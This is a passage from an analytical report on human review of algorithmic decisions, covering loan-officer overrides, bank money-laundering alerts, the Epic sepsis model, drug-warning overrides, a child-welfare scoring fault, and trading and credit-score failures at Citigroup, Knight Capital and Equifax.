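The officers' 0.209% average gain depends heavily on assumptions about what would have happened if the lender had followed the AI. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the lender made a profit of 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that people with lower limits borrow proportionally less, so under the AI's limit this borrower would have drawn 50,000 yuan and the profit would have been 3,491 yuan. Under that assumption, the officer's decision gained the lender 2.44% of the amount lent.

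But the borrower drew no more than the AI would have allowed. If the borrower had drawn 100,000 yuan under the AI's limit too, the higher interest rate would have brought in about 6,982 yuan, and the officer would have lost about 1% instead. The researchers think borrowing rises with the limit, and the two are closely related in their data, but this may be partly because officers give higher limits to people who need more money. When the researchers assumed instead that borrowers draw a fixed amount up to the AI's limit, most of the effects in the table shrank, and several were no longer statistically significant.

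The estimate also doesn't count the losses the AI would have avoided by refusing borrowers who later defaulted. For each loan the AI would have refused, it assumes that the lender would have lent the money to somebody else at the previous month's average interest rate, with the same default risk as the real loan. This assumption affects more than half of the loans and favours the officers.

Defaults caused only small losses in this sample, which limits the bias. About 16% of the loans were more than ten days late at some point, but the lender nearly always recovered the money. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the lender's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates. When borrowers almost always repay in the end, a larger loan is usually more profitable. The difference in loan amount explained far more of the officers' gain than differences in interest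 rate or term did. A year with few losses therefore provides little evidence about whether the officers' larger loans would be wise in a recession.

### What loan records leave out

A privacy law required the Chinese lender to delete the applications it rejected. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the comparison, since the AI and the officer both refused those applicants. This is reasonable if the only question is what officers add to the AI, but the records omit any applicant whom both wrongly refused. The officers also rarely refused a loan that the AI had recommended, so the records contain a lot of evidence about officers who lent against the AI's advice and almost none about officers who stopped a bad loan.

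A bank can measure the total effect of its reviewers without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. It would randomly assign some applications to the usual process with underwriters and the rest to the model alone, then compare profit per application rather than per loan. Suppose each group has 1,000 applications. The model alone grants 600 loans, of which 30 default. At the €500 gain on a repaid loan and €4,500 loss on a default used earlier, the profit is €150,000. With underwriters, the bank grants 640 loans, of which 33 default, and the profit is €155,000. If the underwriters read 200 files at €90 each, their time costs €18,000 and adds only €5,000 in profit, so the bank loses €13,000 by using them.

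The comparison reflects wrongful refusals because they reduce the number of profitable loans in a group. It doesn't identify the applicants who were wrongly refused or measure the harm to them. A real test would also need many more applications, since a difference between 30 and 33 defaults could easily be due to chance.

None of the models in these studies was known to have broken. The gains came from staff correcting ordinary errors in working models, particularly about people and companies with little data. This supports the idea that an underwriter can catch an isolated error, but it is much weaker evidence that staff would notice a fault affecting every file.

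A half-hour conversation should help catch such a fault, because a broken data feed can't affect what the applicant says. An officer who hears that an applicant runs a small noodle shop would probably question a report of enormous income. But the Chinese lender's officers might still approve too many loans, because incomes reported in cents would make the AI recommend too many, and these officers seldom refused a loan that it recommended.

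The most useful response to a faulty data feed would be to ask for the original bank statements. Chen and colleagues treat such requests as a sign of algorithm aversion when the AI has already processed the documents, and found lower gains on those loans. Asking again is mostly a waste of time when the data are correct, but the estimated loss was only 0.48% of the amount lent on 17.6% of loans, or less than 0.1% across all loans. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all the features together. Preventing a loss of 1% of a year's lending about once every twelve years would cover it. Training officers to stop asking would save a lender a little money each year but remove one of its few independent checks on the data.

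### How to read an override rate

An override rate shows how often people depart from a model, but not whether they should have. For yes-or-no decisions, the relationship is simple. If people override a share *r* of recommendations and a share *q* of those overrides are right, accuracy changes by

*r* × (2*q* − 1)

because each correct override fixes one error and each incorrect one creates an error. In the German bank, *r* was 30% and *q* about 45%, which gives the loss of 3 points. With the same override rate and *q* at 60%, the bankers would have improved accuracy by 6 points.

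In lending, the *q* an override needs to pay off depends on its direction. With the 10% threshold used earlier, granting a loan that the model would refuse pays off on average only if more than 90% of such borrowers repay. Refusing a loan that the model would grant saves the bank money as long as more than 10% of those applicants would have defaulted. An underwriter whose refused applicants would have defaulted 15% of the time saves the bank €250 per refusal, despite being wrong about 85% of them. Because of selective labels, the bank's records are most informative about the first kind of override, which has the stricter standard.

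An override rate also depends on which cases the bank counts. The Chinese lender's 60.9%, which would have been a warning sign about the model under SR 11-7, is a share of approved loans. Officers accepted about 11,260 applicants whom the AI had rejected. If they had also refused, say, 50,000 applicants whom the AI rejected, they would have overridden only 18% of its refusals.

The quality of overrides can also change while their rate stays about the same. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, showing staff the algorithm's reasons made overrides more effective but not much more frequent. A bank that monitored only the rate would have concluded that the explanations did nothing. And when staff change a loan's amount or interest rate, as the Chinese officers did, a count of overrides treats an increase of 1,000 yuan the same as one of 100,000.

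A low override rate is just as ambiguous. It can reflect an accurate model, deferential staff, or the trouble an override causes, for example if each one must be explained to a manager. The slider experiment tested a version of this last possibility, and creditors departed further from the model once the software made it easy. To tell these cases apart, a bank needs to record the direction and size of each override, the reason for it, and the eventual outcome where there is one. The researchers used the Chinese lender's written notes to work out which reasons went with larger gains, and a bank could do the same with its own files.

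A sudden change in the override rate is more informative than its level, and the bank can see it without waiting for loans to mature. Suppose underwriters normally override 20 of 400 files a week, and one week they override 48. That is more than six standard deviations above normal, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The model may have broken, the applicants may have changed, or the bank may have introduced a new bonus, and a few calls to underwriters should narrow it down the same day. This alert works only if underwriters still read the files, because a team that accepts every score won't override more often during a fault.

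## Records of alert systems in banks, hospitals and child welfare

Compliance analysts and hospital staff more often start from an alert, whereas underwriters read a file whether or not anything is wrong with it. Most of the alerts turn out to be harmless. Logs from the alert systems record how many alerts people receive and how they respond.

### From an odd deposit to a suspicious activity report

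US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer who deposits $9,500 in cash three days in a row may be splitting a larger sum to avoid the report, a practice investigators call structuring. Banks have long used software with fixed rules to look for patterns like this. When a customer's transactions match a rule, the software raises an alert, and an analyst either closes it or opens a case. If there is a case, an investigator decides whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects these reports. If the bank doesn't file one, it records why.

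Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* has the best public count of these steps. It surveyed 19 large American banks, which the institute represents. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one for every 25 alerts (4%). That ratio is rough, because one report can cover several alerts and staff can also report customers whose activity triggered none. Sidley's *FinCEN looks to financial industry for comment on burden imposed* (2020) cites a 2018 paper by the same institute, which calculated that 42% of the alerts that became cases led to a SAR. If both figures describe the same banks, about 1.5 million alerts became cases, and analysts closed the other 14.5 million, roughly 90%, at the first review.

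Among banks that kept records of law enforcement inquiries, a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports prompted one. If that rate held at all 19 banks, there would be about one inquiry for every 600 alerts. Law enforcement can use a report without contacting the bank, so the number of useful reports is probably higher than the number of inquiries.

Sanctions screening, which compares customers and payments with official lists of banned people and companies, has an even lower yield. The median rate of true matches that the banks reported was 0.00004%, or four in ten million. At that base rate, almost all the alerts from even a very good matching program would be false.

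Banks and FinCEN disagree about how long this work takes. SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, from a group of financial trade associations, estimates 21.41 hours per SAR, against FinCEN's estimate of 1.98. FinCEN left alert review out of its estimate, and explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020) that it lacked detailed data on some steps. The trade associations want lighter rules, but their figure is plausible. At 21.41 hours each, 640,000 reports would take about half the working time of the 14,000 compliance staff in the 2017 survey.

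### What a bank hears after it files a report

According to the American Bankers Association, a bank that submits a suspicious activity report (SAR) typically "hears nothing more". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies mostly do not record how they use these reports, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped. A 2021 law ordered the Department of Justice to publish annual statistics on arrests and convictions that the reports contributed to, but none of the agencies that the department asked provided them.

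Progress since then has been slow. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that FinCEN's surveys about its services had response rates of only 2% to 10%. GAO recommended that FinCEN make the surveys more reliable, but the recommendation was still open in January 2026. In 2025 the Justice Department closed a task force that had been building a database of investigation outcomes across agencies. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes much of this reporting, counts more than 28.7 million reports of all kinds in fiscal year 2025 and accuses FinCEN of still withholding the data needed to evaluate them.

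Better feedback would help some banks much more than others. Ten institutions filed nearly half of the 2.75 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2019, and 56% of filers submitted fewer than ten each. A bank that files eight reports a year could learn the outcome of every one and still not know whether its alert thresholds were right, so it would have to pool its results with those of other banks.

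When a bank doesn't learn outcomes from the police, it judges its alerts by what its own staff decided. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert is unlikely to find out, and the bank records the customer as harmless. If the bank later trains a model on those records, the model learns to repeat the mistake.

### Where the 90 to 95% figure comes from

Writers on money laundering often say that 90 to 95% of alerts are false positives. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University, gives this as the industry average. Furst, in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's site, attributes the figure to a report by the accounting firm PwC. The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* gives a figure of over 95% and attributes it to Global Investigations Review, a legal journal. A footnote in McKinsey's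 *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) gives a rate of more than 90% for most banks and adds that nobody acts on 80 to 90% of the resulting suspicious activity reports.

These sources trace the figure to different origins, two of which are consultancies that sell advice on the problem. The Bank Policy Institute's survey is stronger evidence because it counts alerts and reports at named stages. In that survey, about 90% of alerts did not become cases and 96% did not end in reports, which is close to the familiar figure. That figure is therefore a fair estimate of the share of alerts that large American banks closed in the late 2010s.

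This figure is a poor estimate of how many customers were innocent. Some launderers give analysts a convincing explanation, and some reports describe honest people with unusual finances. The figure also varies with the system, and a rule that looks for one kind of crime can do far better than a general one. For example, *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a live system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts. It reports that the older, rule-based system gave analysts useful alerts 61% of the time.

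### Machine learning that ranks or closes alerts

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) replaced those rules with a machine learning model and a language model that writes an explanation of why each customer looks suspicious. Three analysts worked with the new system for a month. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302 and the share that were useful rose to 89%, so useful alerts about doubled, from 129 to 269. Analysts said the written explanations made review easier. They also said they could keep less urgent accounts under watch for a few weeks, because these often turned bad in that time.

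The analysts decided which alerts were useful after reading the language model's fluent argument that the customer was suspicious. Laboratory studies suggest that such an argument could sway them, so part of the rise may come from analysts agreeing with the model. The test also did not count the money mules that both systems missed.

Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), has published several accounts of banks that apply machine learning to alerts. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) describes a bank whose model gives every alert from the older rules a second risk score. Staff review the high-scoring alerts first, and the software closes the low-scoring ones. Staff then check a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracks the share that the software closed wrongly.

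Rechecking a sample of closed alerts is a sensible way to count missed cases, but a small sample leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose the software closes 500,000 alerts a year and staff recheck 1,000 of them without finding a mistake. The true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 1,500 cases wrongly closed. The check also covers only customers who triggered an alert under the old rules, and its results depend on the second analyst being right.

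Other results from Hong Kong are more impressive but harder to assess. HKMA's *What are the benefits of artificial intelligence in monitoring suspicious activities?* (2024) reports that banks with such systems turn a higher share of alerts into reports, but gives no figures. That share can rise because the model finds more criminals or because it closes more borderline alerts. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) presents four banks as examples for others. One is a global bank whose system monitors more than a billion transactions a month, according to Rowena's *4 Ways Hong Kong Banks Fight Financial Crime Using AI* (2026). False positives fell by 60%, and the bank detected two to four times as much suspicious activity. If 5% of the old alerts were true, those changes would raise that share to between 21% and 34%.

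Another of the four banks gives a partial count of what its old system missed. Its new model moved a group of business customers from medium to high risk. The bank sent 70% of them for investigation and eventually stopped serving 40% over concerns about financial crime. The old model had in effect missed those customers, though the bank's suspicion does not prove that they committed a crime. The count leaves out customers whom both models rated as safe. HKMA is also trying to persuade banks to adopt these systems, so it has little reason to publish a failure.

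*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review, describes a 2020 study in which a model tested at DNB, Norway's largest bank, cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Missing the other 20% is a serious failing for a bank, which has a duty to report suspicion. The study probably relied on the bank's own judgement of what was suspicious. *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering*, which also used DNB's records, counts a transaction as suspicious if the bank's compliance team investigated it thoroughly, because the authorities' conclusions were not available.

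Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, tested models on 20,000 real alerts from the Danish bank Spar Nord. They trained the models on alerts from 2020 and used them to predict whether staff had reported or dismissed each alert from 2021. Given one reported and one dismissed alert, the best model ranked the reported one higher about 75% of the time, where chance would be 50%. If the scores followed the bell curves of signal detection theory, a bank that let this model close the lowest-scored half of its alerts would lose nearly a fifth of its reports, much like DNB. The models saw only simple summaries of each customer's transactions, and a bank could give them more information.

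### Analysts who review suspicious payments

Banks publish little about how analysts handle card fraud alerts. One of the few experiments with working fraud analysts is *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), by Jesus, Belém and colleagues, which used real transactions and a fraud model already in operation. Many of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection software. The analysts worked first with only the transaction data, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation of the score. They were most accurate with the data alone, but also slowest. The score made them faster but less accurate, and the explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy.

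A 2022 follow-up by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues ran the experiment under more realistic working conditions and reached very different conclusions about the explanations, so the ranking of the three screens is uncertain. The trade-off between speed and accuracy still matters to a team with a long queue. In the earlier example, analysts could read 10,000 of 20,880 alerts and recognised 80% of the true ones they read, so the bank caught 34% of suspicious payments. If a score on the screen let them read 15,000 but lowered their recognition rate to 75%, the bank would catch 48%, because fewer alerts would go unread even though analysts would make more mistakes per alert.

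Fraud teams do at least hear from cardholders who dispute payments. Nobody complains about a successful laundering scheme.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released a model that predicts which patients will develop it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in a study published in 2021. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but caught only a third of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, and doctors had already noticed the condition in many of the patients the model caught. The alerts identified 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an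 alert.

One explanation is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order adds little. Results for sepsis alerts also vary widely between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that in earlier studies, emergency department alerts detected from 10% to 100% of cases, with precision between 5.8% and 54%.

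Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Each hospital can adjust this version with its own past records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. At each system, they chose the score threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

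| Health system | Sepsis rate in the analysis | Score threshold (0–100) | Precision per visit | Septic patients left out for lack of a usable score | Share of all septic patients caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

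At the same sensitivity, the first version's precision was between 7% and 14%, so the second version is clearly better. However, a hospital cannot copy another's settings. A score of 20 would raise an alert in Michigan but not in the other three systems.

The last column of the table includes the patients left out of the headline sensitivity of 60%. In a patient's first hour, the model's scores are unreliable until a blood count comes back, so the analysis excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis before then. Some of them were probably so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert, but the model was no help for the others.

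The alert load depends on how a hospital counts alerts, because the model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes and one patient can cross the threshold many times. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the total, but most remaining alerts were still false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports the same pattern for the second version. Precision was 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per score, or 24 false alerts for every true one, which it describes as probably unsustainable in routine care.

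These tests can also overstate the model's accuracy. They count a patient as septic only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If a doctor responds to a false alert by ordering both, the records may count the alert as correct. Treatment may also cause the opposite error by preventing the outcome that would have proved an alert right. Sepsis rates did not change after the four systems switched versions, which is some evidence against a large effect of this kind. But the sepsis counts still leave out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated.

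### Whether sepsis and kidney alerts improve care

An alert's usefulness does not depend on its precision alone. Tarabichi and colleagues published a trial in 2022 in which an emergency department at MetroHealth randomly assigned 598 patients to care with or without alerts from the first Epic model, sent to both doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). Alerting pharmacists, who could prepare the drugs, may have mattered as much as the model. The trial was small and took place in one department.

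Alerts are not necessarily harmless. Wilson and colleagues (2021) studied 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury at six American hospitals and sent doctors alerts for about half of them, chosen at random. Overall, the alerts made no difference to deaths or the progression of the injury. At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the other group. The researchers could not explain this difference, which may be due to chance because it comes from a subgroup of hospitals. The alerts were mostly correct about the diagnosis, so false alarms cannot explain the lack of benefit.

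### Drug warnings that doctors override

When a doctor prescribes a drug that may react badly with another, hospital software often shows a warning that the doctor can override. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these warnings in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Later researchers had experts judge samples of overrides to see how many were justified.

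In a 2014 study of American outpatients, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 53% of medication warnings, and experts judged 53% of those overrides appropriate. Doctors therefore overrode about a quarter of all warnings when the experts thought they should not have. In their 2018 study of hospital inpatients, doctors overrode 73% of warnings, and about 60% of the overrides were judged appropriate.

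The share of overrides that are appropriate varies widely by type of warning. Among inpatients, it was 98% for duplicate drug warnings and 96.5% for allergy warnings, but only 2.2% for warnings that recommended a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. Doctors see all these warnings in much the same form, so the habit of dismissing useless allergy warnings may carry over to the kidney warnings. A hospital that tracks only its overall override rate would miss these differences. If it knew about them, it could safely switch off many of the duplicate drug and allergy warnings and require a reason for overriding the kidney warnings.

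Alert fatigue may arise because people stop noticing a warning they have seen many times, or because they have too many warnings to deal with at once. Ancker and colleagues (2017) looked for both causes in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The chance that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, so a fifth reminder would have only about a quarter of the first one's chance. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. But responses to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time, which suggests that the number of alerts matters more than how long they have been in use.

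Fewer and better-graded warnings change what doctors do. A 2009 study by Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. Doctors followed 29% of warnings at the hospital that graded them by severity and 10% at the one that showed them all in the same way. For the most severe interactions, the hospital with graded warnings required doctors to drop one of the drugs, and all of them complied, compared with 34% at the other hospital. The study did not measure whether patients were healthier.

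A hard block can also delay treatment that patients need. In a trial that Strom and colleagues published in 2010, a block that was nearly impossible to override stopped doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. Doctors dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A bank's hard block on a very suspicious payment does similar harm if the payment is genuine and is for a house purchase that must complete the same day.

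### Child welfare workers with faulty scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found a case that, unlike those above, shows how staff behave when the software itself breaks. It comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a child protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. Two models use public records about the family to estimate the chance of another call about the child and the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child on the call. If any child's removal score is 18 or higher, the screen labels the call a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

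After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries wrongly returned zero. For example, the tool might have counted no earlier contact with child services for a family with a long history of it. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low and others too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have shown, using calls up to December 2017.

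Workers used more than the displayed score to decide which calls to investigate. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. For families who should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

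Workers were worse at recognising scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. The lower rate is encouraging, particularly because dropping a call required a supervisor's approval. Some of the mislabelled calls may still have warranted investigation, since a correct score of 17 also indicates high risk. Below the highest scores, workers treated overestimated calls much like correctly scored ones.

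Later decisions support the workers' judgement. When a worker sends a call for investigation, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low received services, compared with 15% of the others.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the correct scores were calculated later, after some records had changed. If an investigation uncovered new facts about an adult in the household, the recalculated score might rise. The original score would then look too low for the families workers had chosen to investigate, and the workers would seem more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these ordinary changes affected the scores less than the database fault did.

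Evidence of how staff respond to wrong scores is rare because it requires a real fault, a saved copy of the wrong scores, a way to work out the right ones and an organisation willing to admit the fault. An experiment could not ethically replace it, because researchers would have to show false scores to people who decide whether to protect a child.

The workers had several advantages over a bank's underwriters. They heard the call, could look up the same public records that the tool had misread, and had made these decisions for years without a score. They also handled calls at every score, while the bank's underwriters see only the middle band of scores.

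The workers corrected individual decisions, but there is no sign that they identified the fault. The screen showed a score without the facts behind it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the error if they had seen those facts. But they might also have trusted the displayed facts and stopped checking the original records. A bank could ask its underwriters to report scores that make no sense, not just override them.

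### How often alerts are true, and who finds out

The systems differ in the share of true alerts, but also in what "true" means and how soon anyone learns it.

| System | What counts as true | Share true | Who finds out, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering alerts, 19 US banks, 2017 | The bank files a report | About 4% | The bank's own staff decide; they rarely hear whether there was a crime |
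| Money mule alerts, new system, 2026 | An analyst finds the alert useful | 89% | The analyst, during the review |
| Sepsis alerts, second Epic model | The patient meets the criteria for sepsis later in the visit | 13% to 26% of patients with an alert | Hospital staff, typically within hours |
| Drug warnings, outpatients | Experts judge that the doctor should have complied | 47% of overridden warnings | Only researchers, after the event |
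| Child welfare investigations, all scores | The family receives services | 44% of investigated calls | A social worker, after visiting |

Hospitals can learn from sepsis alerts much faster than banks can learn from money laundering alerts, even though most alerts of both kinds are false. A hospital could change its alert threshold and compare the results after a few months. A bank that changed its threshold would see at once how many alerts its staff closed, but a conviction could take years, and the bank might never hear about it.

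### Cases that never raised an alert

Precision doesn't measure how many criminals a bank's software missed, so the bank needs other ways to find them. HKMA describes one, which is to change the thresholds and examine the results. Suppose a rule raises an alert for transfers above €20,000. Staff can investigate a sample of transfers between €15,000 and €20,000, and if 3% of those deserve a report, the threshold is probably too high. This test finds cases just below the threshold but misses a launderer who makes hundreds of €300 payments, unless another rule looks for that pattern.

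It also cannot find transactions that never reach the software, as happened on a large scale at TD Bank. The HKMA warned in 2024 that a few banks had failed to account for critical data when they changed their core banking systems, which could leave long gaps in monitoring. A bank can look for such gaps by comparing the number of transactions in its payment system with the number the monitoring software received. This costs little and does not require knowing which transactions are criminal.

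Police inquiries offer a more direct test. If the police ask about 200 customers and the bank had already reported 120 of them, the bank seems to have caught 60%. But the police may have learned of many of them from the bank's own reports, so the true share is probably lower. The bank would need to count only investigations that began elsewhere, for instance with a victim's complaint, but the police seldom tell it how an investigation began.

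When a child welfare worker decides not to investigate a call, nobody visits the family, so the county does not learn what a visit would have found. A later call about the same child provides partial evidence, and one of Allegheny County's two models predicts whether there will be one. Repeat calls cannot reveal harm to a child whom nobody calls about again.

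## Enforcement orders and accident reports on failures that got through

When a safeguard misses something serious, a regulator or accident investigator may later reconstruct the events, sometimes minute by minute, and describe what an alert displayed, who received it and why nobody acted. Several of the systems below were not learned models, but people relied on their alerts in the same way. Most enforcement cases settle, often without the firm admitting the findings. TD Bank, for example, admitted only the facts in its plea agreements.

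### Warnings that nobody acted on

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, and the order system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. No learned model was involved. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader's own check failed. One field on the screen normally multiplied the quantity by the index price, which was $7,684.40. The price feed was down, so the system used a default price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader looked only at this one.

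A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks. The most useful soft block applied to any basket above $100 million, but it did not display the basket's value because of the missing price data. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. A final pop-up showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

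The intended $58 million basket covered 349 stocks, an average of about $170,000 a stock, far below the soft limit of $50 million a stock. It would therefore have raised few of these warnings, if any. The number of warnings was a clear sign of a mistake, but only 18 lines were visible, and they would have looked much the same whether 20 or 700 more followed.

Automatic limits stopped most of the basket:

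| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by hard blocks on single orders | 58 | $248bn |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended automatically after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| Left for the algorithm to sell | 42 | $24.6bn |

None of the people who received alerts stopped the trading. Within six seconds, the trading system raised 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier. When European markets fell, the covering desk phoned other traders and read newswires to find the cause, but did not connect the fall with the alerts on its own system. A separate team watched for disorderly markets, but the Prudential Regulation Authority found that the team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended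 orders. That team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and got no reply.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when the firm's risk system, on a different screen, showed a position of minus $800 million instead of the expected plus $1.1 billion. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10, about 14 minutes after sending it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. The firm lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

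A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but London got one only afterward. Another limit had become too loose. It originally suspended trading in a stock when its price moved by 5%, but staff raised the threshold to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. In an earlier incident, in May 2018, staff noticed an alert about a large rejected order only after the market had closed. The monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size, and the firm's own review recommended that it do so. That incident cost the firm $2.7 million.

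Knight Capital, an American broker, lost far more in 2012 because of a software fault. Its system was not a learned model either. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on only seven of the program's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. Power Peg no longer registered when it had bought enough shares, because Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing the function again.

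On the morning of 1 August, before trading opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had abandoned the Power Peg function nine years earlier, so the message should have puzzled anyone who read it. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The order does not give the number of similar e-mails staff received on an ordinary morning, so it is hard to judge how noticeable these were.

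When trading opened, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server, which sent millions of orders to the market. Senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the cause while it continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

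In about 45 minutes, Knight bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion, losing more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) also fined it $12 million, in the agency's first case under the market access rule. A kill switch would have limited the loss only if somebody had the authority to use it before knowing the cause. A bank that goes back to an older version of a model in an emergency could repeat Knight's failed repair, because the older version may contain the fault.

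### Credit scores that were wrong but plausible

Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, sold wrong credit scores for three weeks in 2022. The statistical models that produced the scores, such as FICO's, worked as designed, but the software that calculated their inputs was faulty. On 17 March, Equifax changed the code on one of its scoring servers and, according to an order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025), introduced test code into the live system. Inputs that depended on the date, such as those about late payments, then used a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date was a year in the past, a late payment from three years ago would have counted as two years old, and the borrower would have looked riskier.

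Equifax calculated that the error had lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points, and those of 139,000 people by at least 25. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* reports that about 88% of the mortgage scores from this server were correct and that fewer than 9% were wrong by 10 points or less. An underwriter who sees a score of 690 instead of 700 has no reason to question it. An Equifax spokesperson told National Mortgage News that the information in people's credit reports had not changed, so customers who checked their reports would not have seen the error either.

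A lender's own monitor would probably have missed the problem too. In a letter about the error, Senator Warren's office cites a large bank that found wrong scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average change of 8 points. Even if every change was downwards, the bank's average score fell by only about 1.4 points. Credit scores have a standard deviation of perhaps 90 points, so a test with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would need about 24,000 applications to detect this fall. A lender that receives 100 applications a day would need eight months to collect that many, and the error lasted three weeks.

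Equifax could have found the error far more easily by running the old and new code side by side on the same files. If 12% of scores differed, a test of 20 files would have shown at least one difference 92% of the time. If the fixed date was the day of the change, the scores would have begun to differ only over the following days, but a test that continued for a few weeks would have caught that too.

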